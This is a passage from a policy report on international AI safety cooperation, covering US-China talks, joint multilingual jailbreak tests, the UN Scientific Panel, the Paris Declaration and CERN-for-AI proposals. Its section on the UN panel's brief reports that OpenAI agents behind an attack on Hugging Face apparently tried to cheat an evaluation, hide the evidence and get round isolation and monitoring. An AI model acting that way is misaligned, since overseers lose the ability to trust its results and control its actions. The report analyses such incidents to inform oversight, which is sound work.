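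An institute can publish the scores and the main lessons for defenders while keeping the records and the simulated network to itself. Other governments then have to trust the institute. They could send it their models for testing instead of asking for a copy of the test, but then they have to trust it with those models. Secure enclaves may one day reduce the need for trust, and Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that keep test data private.

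### Where rivals could work together

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of joint safety research for four risks. The research might advance dangerous AI capabilities generally, help a rival more than one's own country, reveal national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. The table summarises their reasoning.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Reveals secrets | Opportunity for harm |
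|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Low if limited to facts both sides know | Possible, such as details of chips or site security | A hidden flaw could let a partner fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | No direct harm, but states may favour their own firms |
| Infrastructure | Possible, though the effect may be small | Possible, but easier to detect on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of machines, or hidden flaws |
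| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Possible through elicitation methods | High for hacking tests, low for bias tests | Low for shared datasets, higher for joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues find verification and protocols the most suitable areas for international cooperation. Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as how much compute a training run used. The parties can limit what they learn by agreeing on the claim and the method in advance. The Open Skies Treaty limited what members could learn from military flights over each other's territory by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. To reduce the risk of hidden flaws, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find weaknesses.

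Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or requirements for protecting model weights. They mostly record what all parties already know, so sharing them reveals little.

This ranking covers only risks, because Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to later work. A common definition of an incident is safe partly because it doesn't oblige anyone to report one. Joint tests are riskier, but governments would learn far more from them. Verification tools have little use until there is an agreement to verify, but it seems sensible to start on them early. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for measuring nuclear explosions during the Cold War, and this helped their arms control negotiations.

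Bucknall and colleagues suggest that partners could use a shared computing cluster to test verification tools as well as to do joint research. For example, the partners could test a system that confirms how much compute each project used without revealing its data. If the system worked on the cluster, they would have more reason to trust it in each other's data centres.

The paper does not work out where the chips would come from. Under current export rules, the United States could probably stop a cluster with Chinese members by refusing a licence, and it could threaten to do so whenever relations worsened. Neither government is likely to put its newest models on the cluster. It would be more useful for research on open-weight models, which both sides can already download. But many such studies need only a few hundred chips, so it is hard to justify the political trouble of sharing them.

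### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 officials discussed AI again, alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls these exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in the United States and agreed to continue the talks.

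The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement. The difference probably matters little, because Trump's officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general. The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

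US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the countries expect to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they were setting up the incident channel so that either could quickly warn the other. The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

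Bessent said the presidents also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. So far the dialogue has produced a spoken understanding, a planned exchange of testing practices and a warning channel that was still being set up in November. The two governments have not announced any joint tests or shared machines. The plans mostly fall under what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, where rivals have the least to lose by cooperating. The warning channel could still be valuable if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because a prompt warning might keep the victim from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack.

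### Starting without the two powers

Other countries could begin together without waiting for the United States and China. In April 2026 the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Several of these countries already have their own institutes. They could agree on a budget and hire staff while American policy kept changing, as it did four times between June and October. Trump opposes what he calls globalist regulation, and might see even a research institute as a step towards it.

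The founders could also produce work that the two powers would use without joining. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that people in other national institutes and in the United States already use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. They argue that the UK institute can act as an honest broker in technical matters partly because neither AI superpower created it.

The objection to a new international institute is that it would lack access to the systems it is meant to study. The UK institute is the best-funded of its kind and has unusually good relations with American companies, yet it could do nothing when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. A new institute with less experience would probably have more trouble. Anyone can use China's open-weight models, but a Chinese company can keep its next model closed, and outsiders have no access to the models it uses internally.

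A large group of countries would have more bargaining power than Britain, especially if it included the EU, which can demand access to models on its market. But if the United States forbade a company to give that access, the company would face a European fine for refusing and American penalties for complying, and might withdraw the model from Europe. The Commission could then lose its legal basis for testing the model, and European firms would no longer be able to use it.

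This would also hurt the United States, which wants other countries to buy American AI. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the June ban undermined that aim by giving those countries another reason to seek independence from American technology. A group of countries with enough customers could therefore ask for early testing in return for market access. It would be more likely to succeed if its members negotiated together, because any country that accepted a separate deal, as Britain did in October, would have less reason to hold out on behalf of the others.

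## What the existing international bodies have produced

Ten governments already test AI models together, though each still has to negotiate its own access with the companies. Their International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They planned to work on research, testing, shared ways of interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development, according to the mission statement reproduced in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They committed to very little, agreeing to run joint tests and share their own results only "as appropriate".

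In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the Network's name, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government attributed the name change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name probably also made it easier for the United States to stay, because it had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier.

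### What the joint tests found

The Network has no laboratory, so its members run joint tests with their own staff and machines. They ran three in the first year.

| Date | Led by | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, answering from a supplied text, several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | More than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, covering five kinds of harm |
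| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (hacking) | A mix of open and closed models | Agent tasks from public benchmarks |

In the November 2024 pilot, the three institutes found that small differences in method could change a model's scores. The techniques operators use to make a model cheaper to run could also change them. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, but a standard server with eight H100 chips has only 640 gigabytes of memory. An institute with one such server would have to store the weights less precisely, at one byte each, so it would be testing a slightly different model from an institute with two servers.

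The February 2025 exercise examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants, all the members except the United States. Australia had no AI safety institute at the time and drew on researchers from five other organisations, including part of its national science agency. The participants tested prompts in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or with breaches of privacy or copyright. Others were jailbreaks, wordings designed to get round a model's safeguards. An AI judge scored the answers, and human reviewers also assessed them.

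Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers more often in some languages than in others. A judge that misses harmful answers can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5 per cent of prompts in both English and Telugu, and the judge misses a fifth of these answers in English but half in Telugu. It would report 4 per cent for English and 2.5 per cent for Telugu, so the model would wrongly appear safer in Telugu.

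The exercise provides stronger evidence that safeguards vary between languages than it does about how any two languages compare. If the organisers spread 6,000 prompts evenly over ten languages and five kinds of harm, each combination would have 120 prompts. If a model answered 90 per cent of those acceptably, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way.

In July 2025 the same nine members moved on to testing agents. They said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, not how capable or safe the models were. This was sensible, because an agent's score depends heavily on its settings. An agent with a 40 per cent chance of completing a task in one attempt has a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.6³) of completing it at least once in three independent attempts. An institute that allowed three attempts would therefore give the same agent almost twice the score of one that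 allowed a single attempt.

The American and British institutes obtained more useful results by working as a pair. In 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and each ran its own hacking tests. The model solved 13 of the 40 American challenges, one fewer than the best earlier model. It solved 36 per cent of the British apprentice-level tasks, compared with 29 per cent for the best earlier model. The tasks were different and a gap of one challenge means little, so the findings don't really conflict, but an official who read only one set of results could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

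The pair learned something about a new model before the public could use it. The Network's own exercises produced lessons about method that institutes need, but no government could have used those lessons to decide whether a particular model was safe to release.

### What the Network's guidance settles

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists what the members agree on. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, check transcripts for errors, report uncertainty and consider different languages. They should also make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. Few evaluators would object to any of this, but it is still worth writing down, because another institute cannot compare its results with a report that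 leaves out, for instance, the number of attempts.

The members completed their first best-practice guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July, 20 months after the Network began. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they wrote it for third-party evaluators. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, elicitation, keeping logs and finding faults. The part on comparability deals with model settings and scoring criteria, which had caused trouble in the joint tests. The members plan to cover agents in more detail next, although companies were already selling agents when the Network began work on the first guidance.

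In February the members listed five open questions, and individual institutes have since published papers on three of them. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, instead of the model alone. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold successful jailbreaks and datasets on hacking or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, and to begin with light tests. Each paper gives one institute's views, which the others may not share.

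AISI lists no paper on the other two questions, which are how flexible report templates should be and whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm. Governments have most to gain from an answer to the second. If a model solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, a minister still doesn't know how much more likely an attack on a hospital has become. The Network's guidance makes two institutes more likely to arrive at the same score, but they would need a risk model to explain why it matters.

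### Two assessment bodies and one chair

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The two bodies do similar work but relate to governments differently.

The report grew out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. An interim version appeared in 2024 and a full one in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. The second full edition followed in February 2026. Britain commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Bengio leads a team of independent writers. Governments nominate an advisory panel, whose members comment on drafts but cannot veto them.

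The International AI Safety Report relies on published research and company disclosures, with no right to inspect a model or a company's records. The field changes a lot in a year, so two short updates came out in October and November 2025. The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 one. The 2026 edition could be published anyway because it did not depend on American money or approval.

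The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel in August 2025, without a vote. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*). The Secretary-General proposed the list, and the founding resolution allowed no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate said the UN was overreaching its mandate. The panel nevertheless includes two American and two Chinese members.

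Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). This lets the panel publish much faster than the IPCC, whose member governments approve each summary line by line, but it also means no government has committed itself to the conclusions. The UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN bodies. The founding resolution asked the Secretary-General to provide this support from existing resources, so the panel probably has little money of its own.

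The resolution also excludes military uses of AI. This exclusion is hard to apply to hacking, since the same model can look for flaws in a hospital's software or an army's.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security and human rights, and its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern AI well but may find it too late to act once the evidence is clear. Bengio's other report made the same point in 2025. The panel's main advantage is that its reports feed into a dialogue among all UN member states, which first met in Geneva in July. According to the United Nations, the next annual report is due for the dialogue's second meeting, in New York in May 2027.

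### What the panel added to the Hugging Face investigation

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covers the attack on Hugging Face. It came out on 21 September 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI and the outside investigators had published their reports. The panel says it drew on disclosures by both companies, the METR investigation and wider research. It had no laboratory in which to rerun the agents, so it interpreted facts that others had collected.

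The most useful part of that interpretation is its distinction between two kinds of failure, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. An AI system may do the wrong thing because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and more competent systems usually make fewer such mistakes. But if a system pursues a goal that conflicts with the user's, greater competence can make things worse. For example, better reading would help an agent that misreads a rule against using the internet, but better planning would make it easier for an agent that understands the rule and is trying to evade it to succeed. The panel considers the Hugging Face agents' behavior to be the second kind of failure.

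The brief also covers more than the outside investigators did, including events from May onwards and the failures around the agents. The panel found that network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and the response to the attack all failed. It adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. That is a good argument for shared incident reports, and governments may find it more persuasive from an international panel than from a company or a rival state.

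The panel could not check whether OpenAI's records were complete, so anything important that the company failed to log is probably missing from the brief too. The agents' motives are also uncertain. According to the brief, the agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence. Wijk and colleagues had found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Both accounts could be true, because an agent might study a scoring program to cheat it.

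In its press release, the panel called the failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation" of the incident. It also raised the more serious possibility that current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own, and concluded that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". One incident is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, although Bengio pointed out that researchers had observed misaligned goals before. The brief describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar dangers, but it makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is.

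Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to help inform the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Test results from the Network's members would be especially valuable because the panel could compare a company's account with a government's. But the institutes often test models under confidentiality agreements, and the United States, which voted against the panel's membership, is unlikely to volunteer its results.

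### The Alignment Project

The UK institute also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with £15 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the British public funder UKRI, the American charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the total rose to £27 million, about what CERN spends in a week.

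Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some teams also receive computing resources from Amazon. The first round funded 60 projects in eight countries. Even if it had spent the whole £27 million, the average grant would have been only £450,000, enough to fund one researcher for three years at £150,000 a year. The actual average is probably lower, because the institute planned a second round for the summer of 2026.

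The Alignment Project shows how quickly a pooled fund can start when one government is willing to lead. Britain put up money, ran the applications and let others join later, so there was no treaty to ratify and no scale of contributions to negotiate. But the fund depends on that government's continued interest. If a new British government closed it, the partners would have no council through which to object.

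OpenAI provides a fifth of the money, so the project shares the Biosecurity Lab's risk that donors influence which questions researchers study. At least other researchers can check whether a method for controlling AI works. It is too early to judge the research, since the first projects were only chosen in 2026. Most grant holders have no special access to frontier models, so they will probably work on theory or open-weight models.

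### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, the day of the panel's brief, Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) lists 22 initial signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. South Korea is not on the initial list either, so only half of the Network's members supported the call at its launch.

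The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

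The call consists of requests, mostly to parties that did not sign it. No company signed, and "mandatory" testing would require laws that the signatories did not promise to pass. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call creates no agency or testing regime and doesn't specify the thresholds. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomes that week's appeals at the UN but says the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions. Aguirre writes for the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

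The call did at least show how many governments would endorse the idea of an international institution. The number had risen to 32 by the Bridgetown summit in November.

### What the Paris Declaration promises

Fewer governments signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, but companies signed it too. French President Emmanuel Macron presented it at a meeting that about 50 participants attended in person or by video. The Élysée published the same text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

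Sources disagree about who signed the Paris declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) gives the same lists, citing the Canadian prime minister's office, and adds four research and civil society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits the company Sakana AI. The leaders of those three countries took part in the meeting, so the Dutch government may have counted participants as signatories. The three countries may also have signed slightly later, since the declaration remains open for signature.

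The declaration contains promises of very different strength.

| Subject | What signatories promise | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | How much detail, and when |
| Outside evaluation | Developers will support qualified independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate", and in line with existing arrangements |
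| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to stop models within their control, including during training and internal use | When a developer must use them |
| Test results | Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Who decides what is sensitive, who runs the repository and who pays |
| Incidents | Signatories see value in faster and more consistent reporting | Whether to set up a new cooperation mechanism |
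| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | Legal details in each country |

The promise to support outside evaluators adds the least, because a company can keep it by continuing what it already does. For OpenAI, that would include the six-week pilot with Transluce. The promise on shutdown is more specific. It covers models in training and internal use, which the EU's AI Act largely does not regulate and where the Hugging Face attack began. It would not have stopped that attack by itself, because OpenAI did not know the attack was happening.

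### The shared repository of test results

The repository could save institutes much work. According to the declaration, it might hold benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress test results, and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A government without an institute could look up how a model performed instead of relying on the developer's announcement. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggests that a standard format would give the public something clearer than the cryptic warnings companies issue about their own models.

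The Network's joint tests suggest that a standard format will not be enough. Two entries of "hacking: 40 per cent" mean different things if only one evaluator allowed three attempts or used a compressed version of the model. Each entry would have to record the exact model, its settings, the tools it had and how the evaluator scored it. The Network's guidance already covers much of this, and the signatories give the Network a role in making methods and results more comparable.

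Omissions would be harder to deal with. If evaluators ran ten tests on a model and the developer labeled the two worst results sensitive, a reader of the repository would see eight reassuring results and no sign of the others. Medicine had a similar problem with unpublished drug trials, and since 2005 leading journals have required researchers to register a trial before it begins if they want to publish it. Evaluators could register every test in advance and give a reason for each result they withhold. Readers would then know that results were missing without learning the dangerous details.

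### Whether a voluntary declaration is worth having

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that nobody would follow up on the declaration, though he had nothing against its content. He said earlier voluntary arrangements had not worked. The French safety group CeSIA also said the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

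The other weakness is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the commitments can be without the two leading countries. Google and Meta had both signed the Frontier Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, so compared with that agreement, the Paris text lost two of the most important developers.

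According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency's main argument is that the declaration is the first text to combine company commitments with support for a coordinated international response. That claim is somewhat overstated, given the Seoul commitments, but the Paris text does go further on internal use and publication. Companies also have their own reasons to want common rules. At the G7 summit in June, Sam Altman had asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). A company that sells its models in dozens of countries would rather pass one set of tests than many, and the declaration also promises more legal certainty.

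A voluntary text can also bring together governments that want different laws. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, Libnanews reports. Negotiating binding rules between such governments could take years, as the talks on sharing pathogens have. Britain wants to make AI a central topic of its G20 presidency in 2027, which would give the signatories a chance to bring in the United States and China.

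The declaration gives nobody the power to make a company comply, as its critics rightly say. It still seems worth having if governments treat it as a draft for their own laws. The signatories already accept safety standards set by national authorities, so a parliament could make the promise on shutdown or outside evaluation a legal duty without contradicting anything the companies have signed. Until then, the repository is the easiest way to check whether the companies mean what they signed, because anyone will be able to see whether it exists and contains results that a developer would have preferred to keep private.

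## Proposals for a new joint institute and the objections to them

The governments behind the Call for Control asked UN members to explore a new international institution but did not describe one. Researchers had already designed several, and many share the name "CERN for AI" despite having quite different purposes. Juijn and colleagues use the name for a European laboratory that would train frontier models and earn money from them. The Future of Life Institute (2024) uses it for a single facility that would take over frontier training runs, alongside an international agency that would inspect how countries use their computing power. Chatham House notes that some people want a CERN-like body for AI safety, partly because CERN was already a model for joint organisations in molecular biology and astronomy. A minister who endorses a CERN for AI could therefore be agreeing to compete with American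 companies, take over their most important work or study the safety of their products.

### Why the proposals are hard to compare

Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and favours a CERN for AI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he blames the idea's lack of support mainly on the absence of a detailed plan. He points out that even his own definition leaves open which countries would belong, why companies would join, how members would make decisions, and whether the project would replace private AI development or run beside it. A detailed plan would let finance ministries estimate their share of the cost and companies judge what they would have to give up. It would also create opponents, because once a plan names a host city or a voting rule, some governments can see that they would lose.

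*Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, finds no consistent view of the form, function or purpose of such a body, and reduces the many overlapping descriptions to five concepts. It proposes assessing these with a method that the economist Michael Porter devised for companies. Porter's five forces are rivalry among existing competitors, the threat of new competitors, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of buyers. The stronger these forces are in an industry, the less profit a company can expect to make there.

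Porter's five forces method is useful here because it identifies who could withhold something an institute needs. An institute that tests frontier models depends on a few AI companies for every model it studies, and cannot replace any of them with another supplier. Its buyers are governments, which can also turn to their own institutes. An institute that trains its own models depends on chip makers instead, and competes with the AI companies. Both look like weak businesses, but Porter wanted to explain profits, and a public institute may be worth paying for even if it makes none, for example because it provides a free test that prevents accidents in forty countries.

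### A European laboratory with two levels of security

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the detail that Brundage found missing. It comes from the Centre for Future Generations, where Juijn and colleagues also work, and describes the organisation that would spend the €30 billion to €35 billion. The organisation would develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up useful applications, such as managing power grids. At least a quarter of its spending on computing and staff would go to fundamental research, such as how models reach their answers, because the work might otherwise drift towards quick commercial results.

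Petropoulos and colleagues model the organisation of research on ARPA, the American defence agency that funded the internet's precursor. A programme director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before independent experts. If the plan passed, the director would have five to seven years and wide freedom to award grants and choose partners. They accept that most programmes would fail, but think the institution would be worthwhile even if only a tenth reached their goals.

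Programmes would fall into two security tiers. In the lower tier, universities and companies across Europe would do most of the work. The upper tier would cover research that attackers could also use, such as finding flaws in software, which staff would do at a central site with very little outside help. The founding members would be the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and the EU's close partners in the European Economic Area. Other countries could join as partial members for a lower fee, with access only to the lower tier.

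A board with one political representative from each member would appoint the director and decide on major releases. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer political representatives to scientists on this board because governments will try to influence the institution anyway, and an openly political board makes that influence visible. The director would run daily business, and companies could only advise. Two boards of independent experts would audit the institution and advise the members, but the political board would have no formal outside oversight.

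The institution would publish its early models openly. If later models became too dangerous to publish, it would license their weights to selected companies, and it would keep the most dangerous models on its own machines and sell access to them. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that these sales could bring in more than the research costs. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* also suggests paying dividends to members. Members would then earn the most from models they had declared too dangerous to publish, which would give them a financial interest in their own security decisions.

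### Bodies that would not train frontier models

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, law professor Frazier (2024) proposes an international body that would look for AI's risks so that legislators can respond to evidence instead of isolated accidents. He compares it to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where a core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists designs and runs crash tests that have helped regulators improve safety standards. He argues that a national body would lack the money and range of experts to do this for the world, and would lack independence because its government would expect it to serve national competitiveness.

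Even a rich country can abandon expensive research. Frazier recalls that the US House of Representatives voted in 1992 to stop funding a giant American collider while CERN was planning a similar one at about an eighth of the cost. CERN's collider was cheaper partly because CERN already had a tunnel. CERN's members had also promised money that a single parliament could not cancel.

However, Frazier doubts that governments would build a CERN for AI. CERN began with a few neighbouring states that agreed on its purpose, and several of them closed their own physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to Geneva. Governments that each want a national AI champion are unlikely to do the same. CERN Courier also names technological nationalism as an obstacle to new joint organisations, along with the danger that multinational companies will capture them.

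Frazier considers a body like the IPCC more realistic. Since he wrote, the International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel have started to do much of that work, which supports his judgement about what governments will accept. But neither body tests AI models the way the highway institute crash-tests cars. The institute can buy a car from a dealer, whereas nobody can buy a frontier model before its release. Frazier also expects an international body to publish freely because it would have no trade or state secrets of its own. In practice, it would receive developers' secrets along with their models, as Transluce did at OpenAI.

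*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes an AI Safety Project that is closer to a testing laboratory. It would have its own engineers and a large amount of computing power, and would get models through agreements with leading developers. The US and British governments would probably start it with AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would widen later so that developers around the world would recognise the findings.

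The paper, several of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, expresses doubt that companies would agree to this. Participants might steal a model or learn enough to imitate it. The paper suggests limiting membership and dividing information among the staff, but limiting membership makes it harder to win the worldwide recognition the project needs. Events in 2026 partly confirm the doubt. Companies gave deeper access only to evaluators they had chosen, and the US government, which the paper saw as a likely founder, asked the companies to withhold models from Britain.

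The paper also warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from companies. It proposed dual appointments, but these would not suit an institute that tests models, because a researcher also paid by OpenAI, for example, would have a conflict of interest when judging OpenAI. Embedded evaluators who work for another organisation would avoid this conflict. A testing body with 300 staff would also take far fewer people from companies than a laboratory with 3,000.

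The smallest proposal, the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), describes an institute of about 14 resident scholars with a budget of $12 million a year and hardly any need for computing. The institute would follow the example of RAND's early work on nuclear strategy, in which researchers spent about fifteen years developing concepts such as deterrence and second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). These concepts helped governments discuss nuclear weapons, and AI governance may need equivalents. But scholars who work only with concepts cannot find out whether a particular AI model follows its instructions.

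| Proposal | Main work | What it would need most from others |
|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Research, and training trustworthy models | Tens of billions of euros from European governments |
| Brundage | Joint development of secure, safe and very capable models | Leading companies willing to join |
| Future of Life Institute | Frontier training in one facility | A worldwide agreement and control over chip sales |
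| *International Institutions for Advanced AI* | Technical safety research | Access to companies' models |
| Frazier | Identifying and assessing risks | Evidence that others publish |
| Technology Policy Institute | Concepts and strategy | $12 million a year |

### One site or many

A central site is easier to guard and lets researchers from different programmes meet every day. But the host country gains the most, because it gets jobs and legal power over who may enter. The American ban on foreign users of Mythos 5 showed how quickly a government can shut people out. Other members would therefore want an agreement that limits the host's power, like those that protect CERN's premises.

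Governments that don't host the institute will want some of the work done at home. To meet this demand, Petropoulos and colleagues would keep sensitive research at the centre and spread the rest over partner laboratories and several computing hubs. This is fair to more countries, but those without the central site would get little of the work that matters for security. Where the work is done matters less for a testing institute, because testing is easy to divide and companies will probably insist that outsiders study unreleased models on company premises.

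### Safety research alone or model building too

An institute that trains its own model has all the training records and can publish a full account of a failure without anyone's permission. European companies would also gain a supplier that a foreign government could not cut off as easily. An access agreement with a company is unlikely to provide all of these advantages.

The leading AI companies might let a nonprofit examine an unreleased model, but they would object to helping a competitor and would have good reason to refuse an institute that also trains models. Building models would therefore make it harder for the institute to study the ones most people use. Governments could have separate organisations build models and study them, but they would then have to fund both.

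Brundage would avoid the conflict by including the companies. In his plan, a growing coalition of companies and countries would first develop highly secure chips and data centres. It would then agree on a plan for safety, and only then train much more capable models and distribute smaller versions around the world. Companies might readily join the first stage, since many would like chips that are harder to steal from. They would give up far more in the last stage, when the coalition would become the leading developer. The early stages would still be valuable if the companies then refused to continue.

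### Open or restricted results

Open publication helps poorer countries and universities most and lets outsiders find mistakes. Security agencies would object to publishing methods that attackers can use, and governments that had paid might object to non-members getting the same benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests publishing whatever helps safety and having members jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

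That rule works for a better way of detecting deception in a model, which helps everyone and is hard to misuse. It fails when a finding that helps safety is also dangerous, such as a new way to make a model attack a power grid. Someone then has to decide who may see it. If each member could classify results from its own companies, the institute might never publish embarrassing results. An independent panel could decide instead and publish the number of findings it withheld, but governments would have to trust the panelists with secrets.

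### Equal votes or votes by contribution

CERN gives each state one vote in its Council, and Frazier cites scholars who credit this rule with keeping relations among members stable. Petropoulos and colleagues would weight votes partly by investment and require a weighted supermajority for major decisions, but they don't specify the weighting. The table shows three possible weightings for an institute with CERN's 25 members, contributions in the same proportions as CERN's for 2026, and a two-thirds majority.

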